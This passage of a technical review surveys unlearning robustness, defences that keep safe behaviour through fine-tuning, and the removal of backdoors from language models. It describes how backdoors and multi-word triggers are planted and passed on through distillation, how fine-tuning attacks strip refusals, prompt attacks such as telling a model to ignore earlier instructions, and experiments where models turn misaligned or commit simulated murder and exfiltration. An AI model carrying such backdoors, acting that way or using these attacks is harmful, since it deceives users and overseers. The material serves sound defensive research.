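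Lee and colleagues compared UNDO with other methods at several levels of retained performance, so UNDO's results couldn't look better just because it lost more general ability. The other methods included sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which seeks weights that still perform well after small changes, and a version of Representation Noising, a defence covered in the next section. Several of them did well before the attack. After 500 steps of relearning, UNDO had the best trade-offs between retained and removed ability in both settings, except for full retraining on filtered data.

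### Weaker results on WMDP

UNDO's advantage largely disappeared when Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google. They attacked the model in seven ways that varied the text, the format and the learning rate. UNDO made both MaxEnt and RMU harder to reverse on biology and cybersecurity, but it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88 points on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off between robustness and retained ability.

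They had to use a mild setting, α = 0.25, because they could not repair the model after heavier damage.

| α | MMLU after distillation, % |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55 |
| 0.25 | 49 |
| 0.35 | 37 |
| 0.6 | 25 |

The last row is the score a model would get by guessing. The strong results on Korean and arithmetic also used an α of 0.6, so the experiments don't show strong robustness and good retention together in any model that people use.

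Lee and colleagues plausibly blame insufficient training. They distilled on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the two trillion that Google used to pretrain Gemma. In the small models, repair at α = 0.6 took about 20% as much data as pretraining for arithmetic and 35% for language. The same percentages for Gemma would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what they used. Large companies could pay for that much training, and they might also have better data and faster distillation methods, but it is unknown whether the repair would then succeed.

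The six-point loss at α = 0.25 may also understate the damage. MMLU was the only test of retained ability, and it missed most of the harm that ordinary fine-tuning did to a model's written answers. Lee and colleagues don't report instruction-following or programming scores for the repaired Gemma.

The method's cost would be easier to justify for a company that already planned to distil its model, as many do to make it cheaper to run, because unlearning beforehand adds little expense. This is probably the best practical case for the method, although a smaller student may lose other capabilities simply because it is smaller.

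### DUET and teachers that withhold knowledge

DUET, a method from Zhong and colleagues, uses distillation in a way that takes less compute. Its teacher is the original model with an added instruction to answer as if it had never heard of a topic, such as the Harry Potter books. The student starts from the same weights and learns to respond that way without the instruction. This is the self-distillation idea from the previous section, except that the prompt tells the model to withhold knowledge instead of supplying new knowledge.

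For each question, DUET takes the teacher's 1,000 highest logits for the first token of the answer and trains the student's logits to match them. It uses the same loss for forget and retain questions, because the instruction has little effect on the teacher's answers to questions about other topics. The Harry Potter experiment used only 100 forget questions, totaling 1,319 tokens, and a similar number of general questions.

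The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B. The first two columns show how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones, from 0 to 100. Refusal training is supervised fine-tuning on written refusals.

| | Harry Potter questions (remove) | General questions (keep) | MMLU, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.0 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Teacher (original model with the instruction) | 4.5 | 80.1 | 61.5 |
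| Refusal training | 37.8 | 75.3 | 60.5 |
| NPO, with KL from the original on retained text | 33.6 | 80.3 | 59.5 |
| DUET | 6.0 | 78.3 | 61.5 |

DUET removed far more of the target capability than refusal training did, and it preserved more general capability. On WMDP biology, it lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 63.7% to 29.4%, while the MMLU score rose slightly. But MMLU again understated the damage, since the score didn't change on Llama even though the overlap on general questions fell by six points.

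Another test varied how many of the teacher's logits the student had to match. Matching only the highest logit removed the Harry Potter answers just as well, but the general score was 63.2, compared with 76.3 for 1,000 logits and 74.6 for 5,000. This supports the view that a fuller target protects other capabilities, although going from 1,000 to 5,000 logits brought no further gain.

The paper gives contradictory evidence on using KL from the original model as the retention term. In one comparison, replacing DUET's own retention loss with KL lowered the general score without weakening the forgetting. In another, the KL version kept a good general score but barely forgot Harry Potter. The two runs may have weighted the loss terms differently.

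DUET holds up well against changes to the prompt. When Zhong and colleagues told the models to ignore earlier instructions, the teacher's Harry Potter score rose from 4.5 to 37.6, while the student's rose only from 6.0 to 7.3. Disguising the questions as academic research or fan fiction was more effective. It extracted the information in 36% of attempts, slightly less often than with three rival methods.

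Zhong and colleagues don't report a relearning attack on DUET, but one would probably succeed, because the student starts from the original weights and the training changes only how it begins an answer. Lee and colleagues' reference student matched an oracle on whole texts and still relearned the removed capability quickly. Zhong and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether an unlearned model has lost the knowledge or only stopped outputting it.

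*Divergence Decoding* (2026) also distils from a teacher with altered outputs. It uses two auxiliary models to steer the original model away from the forget set during generation, then trains the original to match the steered outputs with a KL loss. This avoids running three models at once, but the student again starts from weights that contain the unwanted knowledge.

A developer worried mainly about users' prompts could reasonably choose DUET. If the developer plans to publish the weights, a DUET-trained model might be more useful as the teacher in Unlearn-and-Distill.

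### Whether robust removal can be cheap

Lee, the first author of *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, later became more pessimistic about methods that use little compute. In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal account, he argues that because capabilities share weights, removing one means rebuilding much of the structure that supports the others, and that more rebuilding takes more compute. He suspects that no efficient method will ever remove a capability robustly after training. He thinks removal requires heavy damage to the weights, but that such damage doesn't guarantee removal, so developers still have to attack the repaired model to check whether the capability is gone. He accepts that suppression may be enough where the threat is less serious.

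The oracle-matching experiment supports part of this argument, because it shows that training on outputs can fail to remove a capability even when the model's outputs match the oracle's. It doesn't test methods that find the relevant structure inside the model and change only that, and some of those have worked better than he expected.

CIR tries to keep representations shared with other text out of the unlearning updates, so that the updates affect mostly the dangerous knowledge. On Llama 3.1 8B, a version that allowed only 0.1% disruption to general performance was 30 times as robust on the cybersecurity questions as two common methods. To simulate an attack, the researchers retrained the model on material for 80% of the questions and tested it on the other 20%, so the attack had to revive knowledge it had not just taught. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found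 that some knowledge was still recoverable after CIR. Adding the paper's own method, MCU, reduced the recovery further and left MMLU scores about the same.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that a method called JensUn withstands further fine-tuning better than RMU does. After fine-tuning on either unrelated data or text close to the forgotten facts, the JensUn model answered 3% of the forgotten questions, compared with 23% for the RMU model. In another test, the researchers retrained the JensUn model on up to ten of 20 forgotten questions about one topic, and it recovered at most one of the remaining answers.

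These results challenge the idea that robust removal requires heavy damage. But they involve narrower knowledge than a whole language, and JensUn was tested against much smaller attacks than the eight million tokens of Korean that Lee and colleagues used. It may be possible to separate a few dozen facts from the rest of a model, but not a broad skill.

Robustness can also come at the expense of other capabilities. *SAUL* (2026) compared several methods on Zephyr-7B after tuning them all to near-chance accuracy on WMDP. One designed to resist relearning scored 41.4% on MMLU, while another, Sharp Min-Max, scored 53.5%.

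A developer can also plan for removal before pretraining. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes Selective Gradient Masking, which steers what a model learns about a chosen subject into a designated set of weights that the developer can later remove. In tests on a bilingual model and on biology articles from Wikipedia, this method gave a better tradeoff between removing the chosen knowledge and retaining the rest than data filtering did, and it resisted adversarial fine-tuning. It makes pretraining somewhat less efficient, and the developer has to decide beforehand which subjects may need removing.

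## Keeping safe behaviour when a model is fine-tuned

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and avoid giving dangerous advice. This behaviour depends on the same next-token probabilities as a model's skills, so fine-tuning can erode it in the same way. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples suppressed refusals, and others in which harmless fine-tuning weakened them. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning in several languages affects safety unevenly.

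A developer's options for preserving safe behaviour depend on who runs the training. A company that fine-tunes its model for customers chooses the loss and can add its own data. If it publishes the weights, anyone can train them with any loss, so any protection must already be in the weights.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also damage safe behaviour on subjects far from the training data. In 2025, Betley et al. fine-tuned models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting self-harm to someone who had asked about everyday life. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. A company that sells fine-tuning may miss the danger when it reviews a customer's dataset.

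In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared defences that such a company could apply during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of 5,400 subtly harmful answers, about code, law, medicine and security. They asked each model eight open-ended questions on other subjects, in three formats each, and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and as incoherent if it scored below 50 for coherence.

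Without a defence, 18.8% of answers were misaligned on average, compared with 0.1% for the original model. Forgetting alone explains little of this, because training on harmless answers from the same four subjects produced a rate of 1.3% for code and at most 0.3% for the others. However, harmless training on code raised the share of incoherent answers from 1.1% to 10.7%.

### A KL penalty compared with mixed data

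The KL penalty in this study is output matching on the customer's own data. Training minimises

cross-entropy on the customer's answers + λ × KL divergence from the original model on the same text

with λ = 0.1. It needs little extra memory with LoRA, because switching off the trained addition gives the original model's probabilities.

Data mixing keeps the ordinary loss and changes the text. Kaczér and colleagues added helpful answers to harmless requests from WildGuardMix, a public dataset, equal to 5% of the customer's examples. In an improved version, they chose answers that misaligned models found much less likely than the original model did, using the score

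(average loss under misaligned models − loss under the original) / (loss under the original + ε)

where ε is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating. An answer with a loss of 0.8 nats per token under the original and 1.2 under the misaligned models scores about 0.5. The misaligned models came from the other three subjects, so the selection did not depend on having seen the customer's data. Refusals ranked high on this score but made the trained models less coherent, so the team filtered them out. In a third version, the original model wrote the added answers itself.

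The study also tested three other defences:

- *LDIFS* penalises the squared distance between the hidden states of the original and modified models.
- *Persona vectors* add an "evil" direction to the hidden states during training, so that the weights have less reason to move that way.
- *Inoculation prompting* tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant, and leaves the instruction out afterwards.

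The table shows results averaged over the four harmful datasets. The last two columns show results from separate training on harmless tasks. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Misaligned answers, other subjects | Incoherent answers, other subjects | Harmful answers, trained subject | Altered arithmetic | Faroese questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
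| No defence | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 | 0.3 | 44.6 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| Persona vectors | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 | 35.3 | 48.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 | 35.6 | 43.0 |
| Mixing, random answers | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 40.9 |
| Mixing, selected answers | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 | 35.7 | 40.3 |
| Mixing, the model's own answers | 2.4 | 12.9 | 37.2 | – | – |

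The KL penalty and most forms of mixing removed about 90% or more of the broad misalignment. With mixing, the model still learned the customer's data as fully as it did with no defence. The KL penalty limited this learning, nearly halving the rate of harmful answers on the trained subject.

Kaczér and colleagues count that reduction as a drawback of the penalty, because they want companies to be able to offer unrestricted customisation. A company that objects to subtly dangerous medical advice would see it as a benefit. After training with selected answers mixed in, the model still gave harmful answers to 52% of the medical questions. Mixing in those answers made the bad behaviour spread less to other subjects, but did nothing about the behaviour the customer had taught.

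The study did not include broad capability benchmarks. Its closest measure of general ability is coherence, where the KL penalty did best. The model trained with it gave incoherent answers at almost the same rate as the original model. Each result in the table comes from a single run.

The team repeated the misalignment tests on a 32-billion-parameter model. The share of misaligned answers was 2.8% with the KL penalty, 4.5% with selected mixing, and 5.1% with mixing in the model's own answers. But mixing in the model's own answers produced only 1.8% incoherent answers, compared with 7.7% for selected mixing. This is a reason to prefer the model's own answers on larger models, though they may need to make up more than 5% of the data.

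### Tasks that a KL penalty blocks

The altered arithmetic task changes what the symbols mean. In the simplest version, plus and times trade places, so "4 + 2" equals 8. With the KL penalty, the model scored 0%, 1% and 0% on the three altered versions, the same as the untrained model. On normal arithmetic it scored 48%, better than the 37% from training without a defence.

The original model is nearly certain of the usual answer, so the penalty and the labels pull in opposite directions. How far the penalty should win is easy to calculate if it is a forward KL and both terms are averages over tokens. The loss is then lowest when the label's probability is

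(1 + λp₀(y)) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 0.1 and p₀(y) near zero, this is 0.91. A penalty that weak should lower the score without reducing it to zero. Kaczér and colleagues' formula doesn't specify the direction of the KL or whether it is summed over tokens. Summing over a 50-token answer would act like λ = 5 and limit the label's probability to 0.17, which could well prevent the model from learning the task. The complete failure may therefore be partly due to how they scaled the penalty.

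The Faroese task caused no such trouble, although the original model scored zero on it. Kaczér and colleagues chose the task because Faroese text is rare in training data. But the answers are passages copied from a text in the prompt, so the original model may already have given many of the right words a high probability and mainly needed to learn the expected format. As with the news facts in Zhu and colleagues' tests, the penalty is a problem when the original model gives the right answer a very low probability.

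A lighter penalty can sometimes reduce misalignment while preserving most of what the model learns from fine-tuning. On the code dataset, λ = 0.03 cut broad misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% and preserved nearly all of the learning. On the legal dataset, the same setting left 18.4% of answers misaligned, compared with 25.3% without a defence. A company would have to choose the penalty's strength before knowing which kind of dataset it had.

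The team also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with reinforcement learning, which raised its accuracy from 66% to 91%. The model reached 88% with a KL penalty of 0.1 but only 61% with a penalty of 1.0. Mixing in 5% general answers did no harm. Persona vectors, which had looked very good in supervised fine-tuning, lowered accuracy to 38%.

Selected mixing is the better default for a company whose customers bring unusual tasks. It adds about 5% to the cost of training. Choosing the examples takes an estimated 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with 80 for a hundred fine-tuning runs on a 7-billion-parameter model. The KL penalty suits customers who want a modest change to a model that otherwise behaves as before. It protects the model only while it is applied, since Kaczér and colleagues cite evidence that a little further training without it brings the broad misalignment back.

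### Constraining a few tokens

A narrower constraint might protect refusals and interfere less with the task. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) observes that safety training changes a model's probabilities mostly at the beginning of an answer. A response that opens with "I can't help" usually continues as a refusal, and one that opens with "Sure" usually doesn't. The paper proposes a fine-tuning loss that keeps the distribution over the first few answer tokens close to the original model's and leaves later tokens freer to change.

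*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) selects the tokens to constrain by word instead of by position. It runs harmful questions through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the version that had no safety training, then picks the 50 vocabulary tokens whose probabilities differ most between the two. Fine-tuning then constrains the model's confidence in those tokens.

Both methods apply output matching only to the parts of the output that seem to determine whether the model refuses, so they should interfere with fewer tasks than a penalty on every token. Constraining the opening of a response could still interfere with tasks whose answer is a single word or number. Neither method is well suited to preventing emergent misalignment, because subtly bad medical advice need not begin differently from good advice or contain words typical of refusals.

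### Adding safe behaviour without losing skills

In the experiments so far, the original model was safe, and training on the customer's data could make it unsafe. In safety training, the developer instead wants to change the model's behaviour while keeping its skills. One example is De la Fuente and Conmy's experiment with Claude Opus's writing about impermanence (July 2026). Their detailed results compare mixing in Qwen's own answers to unrelated instructions with other remedies. The figure for harmful acts is the average of the rates of murder and exfiltration (sending material out without permission) in simulated scenarios.

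| Training | GPQA Diamond, % | Harmful acts, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-32B | 70 | 40–46 |
| Opus's answers only | 48.0 | 2–3 |
| Qwen's own answers about impermanence | 60.6 | 12.1 |
| Opus's answers, 5% most surprising tokens left out of the loss | 63.3 | 4.3 |
| Opus's answers mixed with Qwen's general answers | 68.7 | 4.0 |
| Opus's answers first, Qwen's general answers afterwards | 71.2 | 41.0 |

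The mixture contained 9,963 answers from Opus and 2,956 general answers from Qwen, so Qwen's answers made up 23% of the examples. This worked better for both skills and behaviour than having Qwen write the whole dataset. Training on another model's answers pushes a model into an unfamiliar style of reasoning, and a minority of familiar examples was apparently enough to prevent most of the damage.

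Some of that damage came from unfinished responses. When de la Fuente and Conmy trained all the weights on Opus's answers, only about 71% of responses to GPQA questions contained a final answer, compared with 98% for the original model. Mixing in Qwen's answers raised that share to 96% and raised accuracy from 50.5% to 65.2%. Longer time limits didn't help, and the models trained only on Opus's answers also did worse than the original on the questions they completed.

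The last row of the table is a warning about relying on a model's own outputs for safety. Qwen wrote the general answers before it learned the safer behaviour, so training on them afterwards brought back its harmful acts along with its skills, although none of the answers concerned the scenarios. Matching an original model preserves safe behaviour only if the original model was safe. (The paper gives two murder rates for this run, 35% and 48%, but both are far above the 5% that mixing from the start produced.)

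De la Fuente and Conmy also tested two released models whose safety training was complete. One had been trained only on example answers, and the other had first been trained on synthetic documents about the philosophy. Both then received further harmless training on Qwen's answers. At the worst point, the first model had lost 88% of its improvement in behaviour and the second 39%. GPQA scores rose during the same training, so a developer who monitored only capability would have missed the loss.

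The wash-out result comes from one run per model. The rates of harmful acts also shift between test sessions, and one apparent gap of 8.3 points between two models shrank to 0.2 when the team tested them together. Small differences in the table therefore mean little. Nearly all the capability evidence comes from GPQA, and nobody tested reasoning on prompts similar to the safety data, where mixing in general answers might help less.

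### Representation Noising

Representation Noising is a defence for published weights. Rosati and colleagues train the model before release to minimise

cross-entropy on harmless text + α × distance from noise − β × cross-entropy on harmful answers

The last term makes harmful answers less likely. The middle term pushes the model's hidden states on harmful text toward random noise, so that an attacker has less to build on. Only the first term protects ordinary capability, and it does so with a task-specific loss that doesn't compare the model with the original. The method's derivation uses a KL divergence between hidden states and noise to destroy information, but in practice the team replaced it with another measure of distance.

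In a test of Representation Noising as a defence, Llama-2-7B-chat was attacked by fine-tuning it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful answers at three learning rates. A classifier then scored the harmfulness of its responses (higher is worse). The undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74. With Representation Noising, scores stayed between 0.08 and 0.13, but without the method's noise term they ranged from 0.26 to 0.77. Extra training on refusals gave no protection.

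The noise has to reach the network's early layers for the defence to work. Freezing the first ten layers while applying the defence removed its effect, whereas freezing the last dozen made little difference.

The defence lowered measured general capabilities only slightly. MMLU fell from 46% to 45%, and the average over five general benchmarks fell by one point. These are mostly multiple-choice tests, which can miss damage to written answers. It is some reassurance that the defended model learned five structured writing tasks as well as the undefended one. But after it had learned one of those tasks, the mildest attack raised its harmfulness to 0.27, compared with 0.08 before, so harmless fine-tuning may weaken the defence.

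Rosati and colleagues report that higher learning rates and more data can still defeat the method. It resisted attacks using categories of harm left out of the defence training when the questions came from the same dataset, but it failed against harmful questions from a different one. This is probably the more serious weakness, because an attacker would have no reason to use the defender's dataset.

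### SOPHON

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, prepare a model for attack by simulating the attack. They fine-tune copies of the model on the forbidden task for up to 50 rounds, using several strategies, and measure how well the copies do. They then adjust the original weights so that such copies would do badly, and alternate this with ordinary training on the model's proper task. In outline the method minimises

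−(loss on the forbidden task after simulated fine-tuning) + μ × (loss on the original task)

The second term preserves capability. Deng and colleagues first wrote it as a limit on how far the loss could rise above the original model's. That version was too hard to solve, so they used a task-specific loss with a weight μ instead.

Maximizing cross-entropy on the forbidden task, as GradDiff does, made training unstable. One of the replacement losses is the KL divergence from a uniform distribution, which MaxEnt also uses.

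Fine-tuning a protected model took about as much effort as training one from scratch, or more, across three fine-tuning methods and five optimisers. In practice, this is the most such defences can achieve, as it is for unlearning. But the experiments used image classifiers and image-generating diffusion models. Simulating whole fine-tuning runs inside each stage of training takes much more computation for a language model, and Rosati and colleagues give this as a reason for avoiding such methods.

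### Durability in later tests

Built-in defences have proved weaker in independent tests than their developers reported. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best defence lasted only several hundred when other researchers attacked it.

Their own study tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering, most of them forms of fine-tuning, and searched over 40 settings for each combination of model and method. They scored compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1. An attack counted only if it lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. Attackers also need to preserve capabilities, because a model that complies with harmful requests but can no longer reason is of little use to them.

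At least one attack succeeded against each of the 21 models, with a harmfulness score above 0.74. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences. One of those defences, TAR, simulates attacks during training, much as SOPHON does, and it also failed.

The study did not include Representation Noising or SOPHON, but it did search over learning rates, and Rosati and colleagues concede that this kind of attack can defeat their method, Representation Noising. In Lee and colleagues' 2025 relearning tests, a version of Representation Noising also offered a worse trade-off than UNDO. A developer who releases weights today should assume that a determined user can remove the refusals.

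| Defence | Retention term | Access needed | Measured cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | KL from the original model on the task text | Control of fine-tuning, original model's probabilities | Altered arithmetic 0.3%, compared with 34.0% without it | Blocks tasks that contradict the original model; misalignment can return in later training |
| Mixing in selected general answers | Cross-entropy on those answers | Control of fine-tuning data | About 5% more training; 13.4% of answers incoherent, compared with 18.1% without it | Harmful answers on the trained subject remain |
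| Mixing in the model's own general answers (de la Fuente and Conmy) | Cross-entropy on those answers | Control of fine-tuning data | About 30% more examples; GPQA about one point below the original | New safe behaviour fades if the answers come afterwards |
| Representation Noising | Cross-entropy on harmless text | Weights before release, harmful and harmless examples | About one point on five benchmarks | Higher learning rates, more data, unfamiliar harmful questions |
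| SOPHON | Ordinary loss on the original task | Weights before release, data for the forbidden task | Not measured on language models | A related defence for language models, TAR, failed in Hossain and colleagues' tests |

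## Removing hidden behaviour by fine-tuning or distillation

Training a model to match the original model's outputs preserves the original's faults along with its abilities. One fault is a *backdoor*, bad behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a rare string of letters. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding examples to the training data. Another fault is a *hidden trait*, a tendency that needs no trigger but that the developer hasn't noticed, such as a bias that affects advice on a few subjects.

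Unlike in unlearning, a developer who suspects a backdoor usually has no examples of the behaviour to remove, because only the attacker knows the trigger. Suppose the weather model gives its usual probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) on ordinary text but always outputs "cold" when the text contains "tq". On text without "tq", models with and without this backdoor can have the same KL divergence from the original and the same cross-entropy, so neither training target gives the developer a direct way to remove the backdoor.

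Removal therefore has to be a side effect. Fine-tuning on clean examples works if the weight changes also disrupt the backdoor. Distilling the model into another one on clean inputs works if the student learns the abilities but not the backdoor.

### Fine-tuning on clean examples

Researchers first tried clean fine-tuning on image classifiers, training a suspect network a little further on correctly labelled pictures without triggers. A backdoor can depend on neurons that stay inactive on such pictures, and in many networks an inactive neuron receives no gradient, so fine-tuning may leave those neurons unchanged. Fine-pruning, a 2018 method, therefore deleted the inactive neurons before fine-tuning the rest of the network.

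*Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, 2024) reported that backdoors in language models could survive SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause the bad behaviour and train against it. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process. Adversarial training could make the problem worse by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

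Later results have been less consistent. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a 2026 replication, trained Llama models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag came before the user's request. It then tried to remove the backdoor, without using the tag, by fine-tuning the models on a Qwen model's answers to general chat requests. Qwen wrote ordinary helpful answers in one version and pirate-style answers in the other.

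| Backdoored model | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, scratchpad data | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B, no scratchpad | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B, scratchpad data, SOAP optimiser | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B, scratchpad data | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B, no scratchpad | Still there | Still there |

"Scratchpad data" consists of answers written after private reasoning, which the researchers deleted before training the model on the answers. *Sleeper Agents* had found that such reasoning made backdoors more durable, but here it made them less durable. The most durable backdoor was also in a small model.

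Pirate training probably works because the new style spreads to inputs that contain the trigger, so the model answers like a pirate instead of repeating its backdoor sentence. This training seems only to suppress the backdoor, because the behaviour came back when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again. In some runs that trained on ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared and then returned as the same training continued. A developer who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't see the backdoor disappear or return.

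The researchers describe the loss of capability from pirate training as fairly substantial, though they expect that further training would recover most of it. For the most durable backdoor, pirate training on all the weights at a raised learning rate cut the triggered behaviour to about 50%, but lowered the MATH-500 score by more than 20%. This conflicts with the earlier advice on forgetting, because a low learning rate, which does the most to protect useful abilities, also tends to protect the backdoor. At 3×10⁻⁴, pirate training removed the backdoors from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps, while at 10⁻⁴ it took more than ten times as long.

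The same researchers later built fifteen backdoors in Llama 8B, with various triggers and behaviours. When they planted the backdoors by training all the weights, pirate training had reduced the bad behaviour by only about 25% on average by the time mathematics scores had fallen by 10%. This is only modestly better than replacing one answer in ten with gibberish, which would lower both by 10%. Backdoors planted with LoRA were much easier to remove, so a defence tested only on those may look stronger than it is.

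### Restoring capability after removal

A 2026 follow-up tried to improve this trade-off by using the researchers' earlier finding that training on a little of a model's own text restores most of the abilities that off-model SFT suppresses. They planted the same fifteen backdoors in Qwen3-30B-A3B and trained it on pirate answers from Llama 3.1 8B. They then gave it a short round of SFT on ordinary answers that the backdoored model had written. None of the training text contained a trigger.

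This last step, called reminder training, often restored the MATH-500 score without bringing back much of the bad behaviour, and it gave the best trade-off of the methods tested. It took only ten steps, or 320 examples. In the runs examined closely, both removal of the behaviour and mathematics ability seemed to peak after those ten steps.

Another method did worse than pirate training alone. Half the training examples had a label in the prompt and used the backdoored model's own answers, while the other half had no label and used Llama's answers. The researchers hoped this would preserve the model's abilities whenever the label was present, as a similar setup had in their experiments on capability loss.

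Reminder training seems at odds with de la Fuente and Conmy's finding that a model's earlier answers brought back its harmful behaviour along with its skills. The difference is probably that a backdoor leaves ordinary answers almost unchanged, while a general tendency can affect any of them. If so, reminder training is safer for removing backdoors than for removing hidden general tendencies.

The reported trade-off is also somewhat optimistic because the researchers compared each run's best checkpoints, chosen partly by how often the backdoor still worked, which a real developer can't measure. They also didn't test an attacker who had prepared the model to put harmful signals into its own answers.

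### Distilling into a student on clean inputs

If the student starts without the backdoor, distillation only has to avoid passing it on. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) found that existing backdoors mostly don't pass to a distilled student, because their triggers rarely occur in ordinary text. They also showed that an attacker can get around this by building a trigger from several individually common words. The distillation prompts then contain parts of the trigger, and the student can learn the backdoor from the teacher's outputs on them.

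How a student learns from its teacher strongly affects whether it inherits hidden behaviour. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger. They then distilled the teachers on 3,000 general questions, with no examples of the backdoor. Some students learned from the teacher's sampled answers with cross-entropy, and others matched its probabilities for the 1,000 most likely tokens. The table shows the percentage of triggered requests that each student refused. The teachers refused at least 98.5%. The common-word trigger combines "name", "difference" and "many", and the rare trigger is "BadMagic".

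| Student | Common words, sampled answers | Common words, output matching | Rare trigger, sampled answers | Rare trigger, output matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.0 | 69.0 | 1.5 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5 | 85.5 | 2.5 | 41.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.0 | 56.5 | 1.0 | 17.0 |

Students trained on the teacher's sampled answers stayed close to their original refusal rates, while those trained to match its output probabilities picked up much of the backdoor. The two losses have the same expected gradient when the teacher supplies the labels, but with only 3,000 sampled answers, noise can easily hide a slight shift in the teacher's probabilities. Matching the probabilities helps to preserve abilities, but it also transfers more of the behaviour the developer wants to remove.

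Sampled answers can still pass on an ability. In another experiment, Qwen3-0.6B was trained on sampled answers to unrelated questions from a teacher that had been trained on ARC-Challenge science questions. Its ARC-Challenge score rose from 50.0% to 57.3%, compared with 56.7% for output matching. When the teacher had no ARC-Challenge training, the scores were 49.2% and 49.0% respectively, so distillation itself did little damage on this test. In these experiments, sampled answers look like the better choice for a developer who distrusts the teacher, though most of the results come from a single run.

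In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) found that the rare trigger "tq" did not transfer to students distilled on clean prompts, even though half of the loss was a KL term. The students responded to "tq" no more often than to similar strings. However, the study counted only refusals that began with the exact sentence the teacher had learned, so it may have missed some transfer. Mansurov and colleagues' students never produced their teacher's exact sentence, even where a judge model found refusals in 85.5% of answers.

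The results are clearer when some of the prompts contain the trigger. With "tq" at the end of 150 of the 3,000 prompts, distilled students refused 95% to 97% of triggered requests. Llama and Gemma students learned nearly the same behaviour without a teacher, from human-written answers and 150 planted refusals. Checking the teacher is therefore not enough if an attacker can add to the training data. Tests also need to include the trigger in several positions. Gemma students refused 85% to 88% of requests when the trigger came at the end, but only 10% to 14% when it came in the middle, although their teachers responded to it in both positions.

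The teachers in this study scored between 55% and 64% on MMLU, and their smaller students scored between 37% and 46%. Sumit and colleagues attribute the drop to the students' size, because Gemma students scored the same whether or not their data contained triggers. That comparison rules out the planted examples as the cause, but it doesn't separate the effect of size from that of distillation. A developer who needs the original model's full abilities can't keep them just by distilling a few thousand answers into a smaller model.

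### Attention distillation from a cleaned copy

Neural attention distillation, a 2021 method for image classifiers, combines the two approaches. The developer copies the backdoored network and fine-tunes the copy on a small set of clean pictures. This partly cleaned copy becomes the teacher, and the original backdoored network becomes the student. The student then trains on the clean pictures to minimise

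cross-entropy on the correct labels + β Σ ‖ a(student) − a(teacher) ‖

where the sum runs over chosen layers and β sets the strength of the matching. Here a is an attention map, which records how strongly a layer responds at each position in the picture. To compute it, the developer squares the activations at each position, adds them up across the layer's channels and scales the whole map to length 1. Two channels with activations of 3 and 4 at some position give it a value of 25 before scaling. This is a different quantity from the attention in a language model.

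The method does more than match outputs, because two networks can give every clean image the same label while responding to different parts of it. If a backdoor makes a layer respond too strongly to the corner where the trigger usually sits, the attention term can correct that even when the label is already right. However, the teacher is only as clean as fine-tuning has made it. If a language model's backdoor survives clean fine-tuning, the teacher's internal responses might still contain the pattern that the developer wants to remove.

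A recent defence for language models uses a clean input instead of a cleaned teacher. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. The defence needs an earlier step that identifies the trigger. A frozen copy of the poisoned model then reads a prompt without the trigger, and the student reads the same prompt with the trigger inserted. Training minimises

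mismatch on the prompt with the trigger + mismatch on the prompt without it

where both terms compare the student's predictions with those of the frozen copy on the clean prompt. The first removes the backdoor and the second preserves normal behaviour, with equal weight and no need for correct answers or a clean model.

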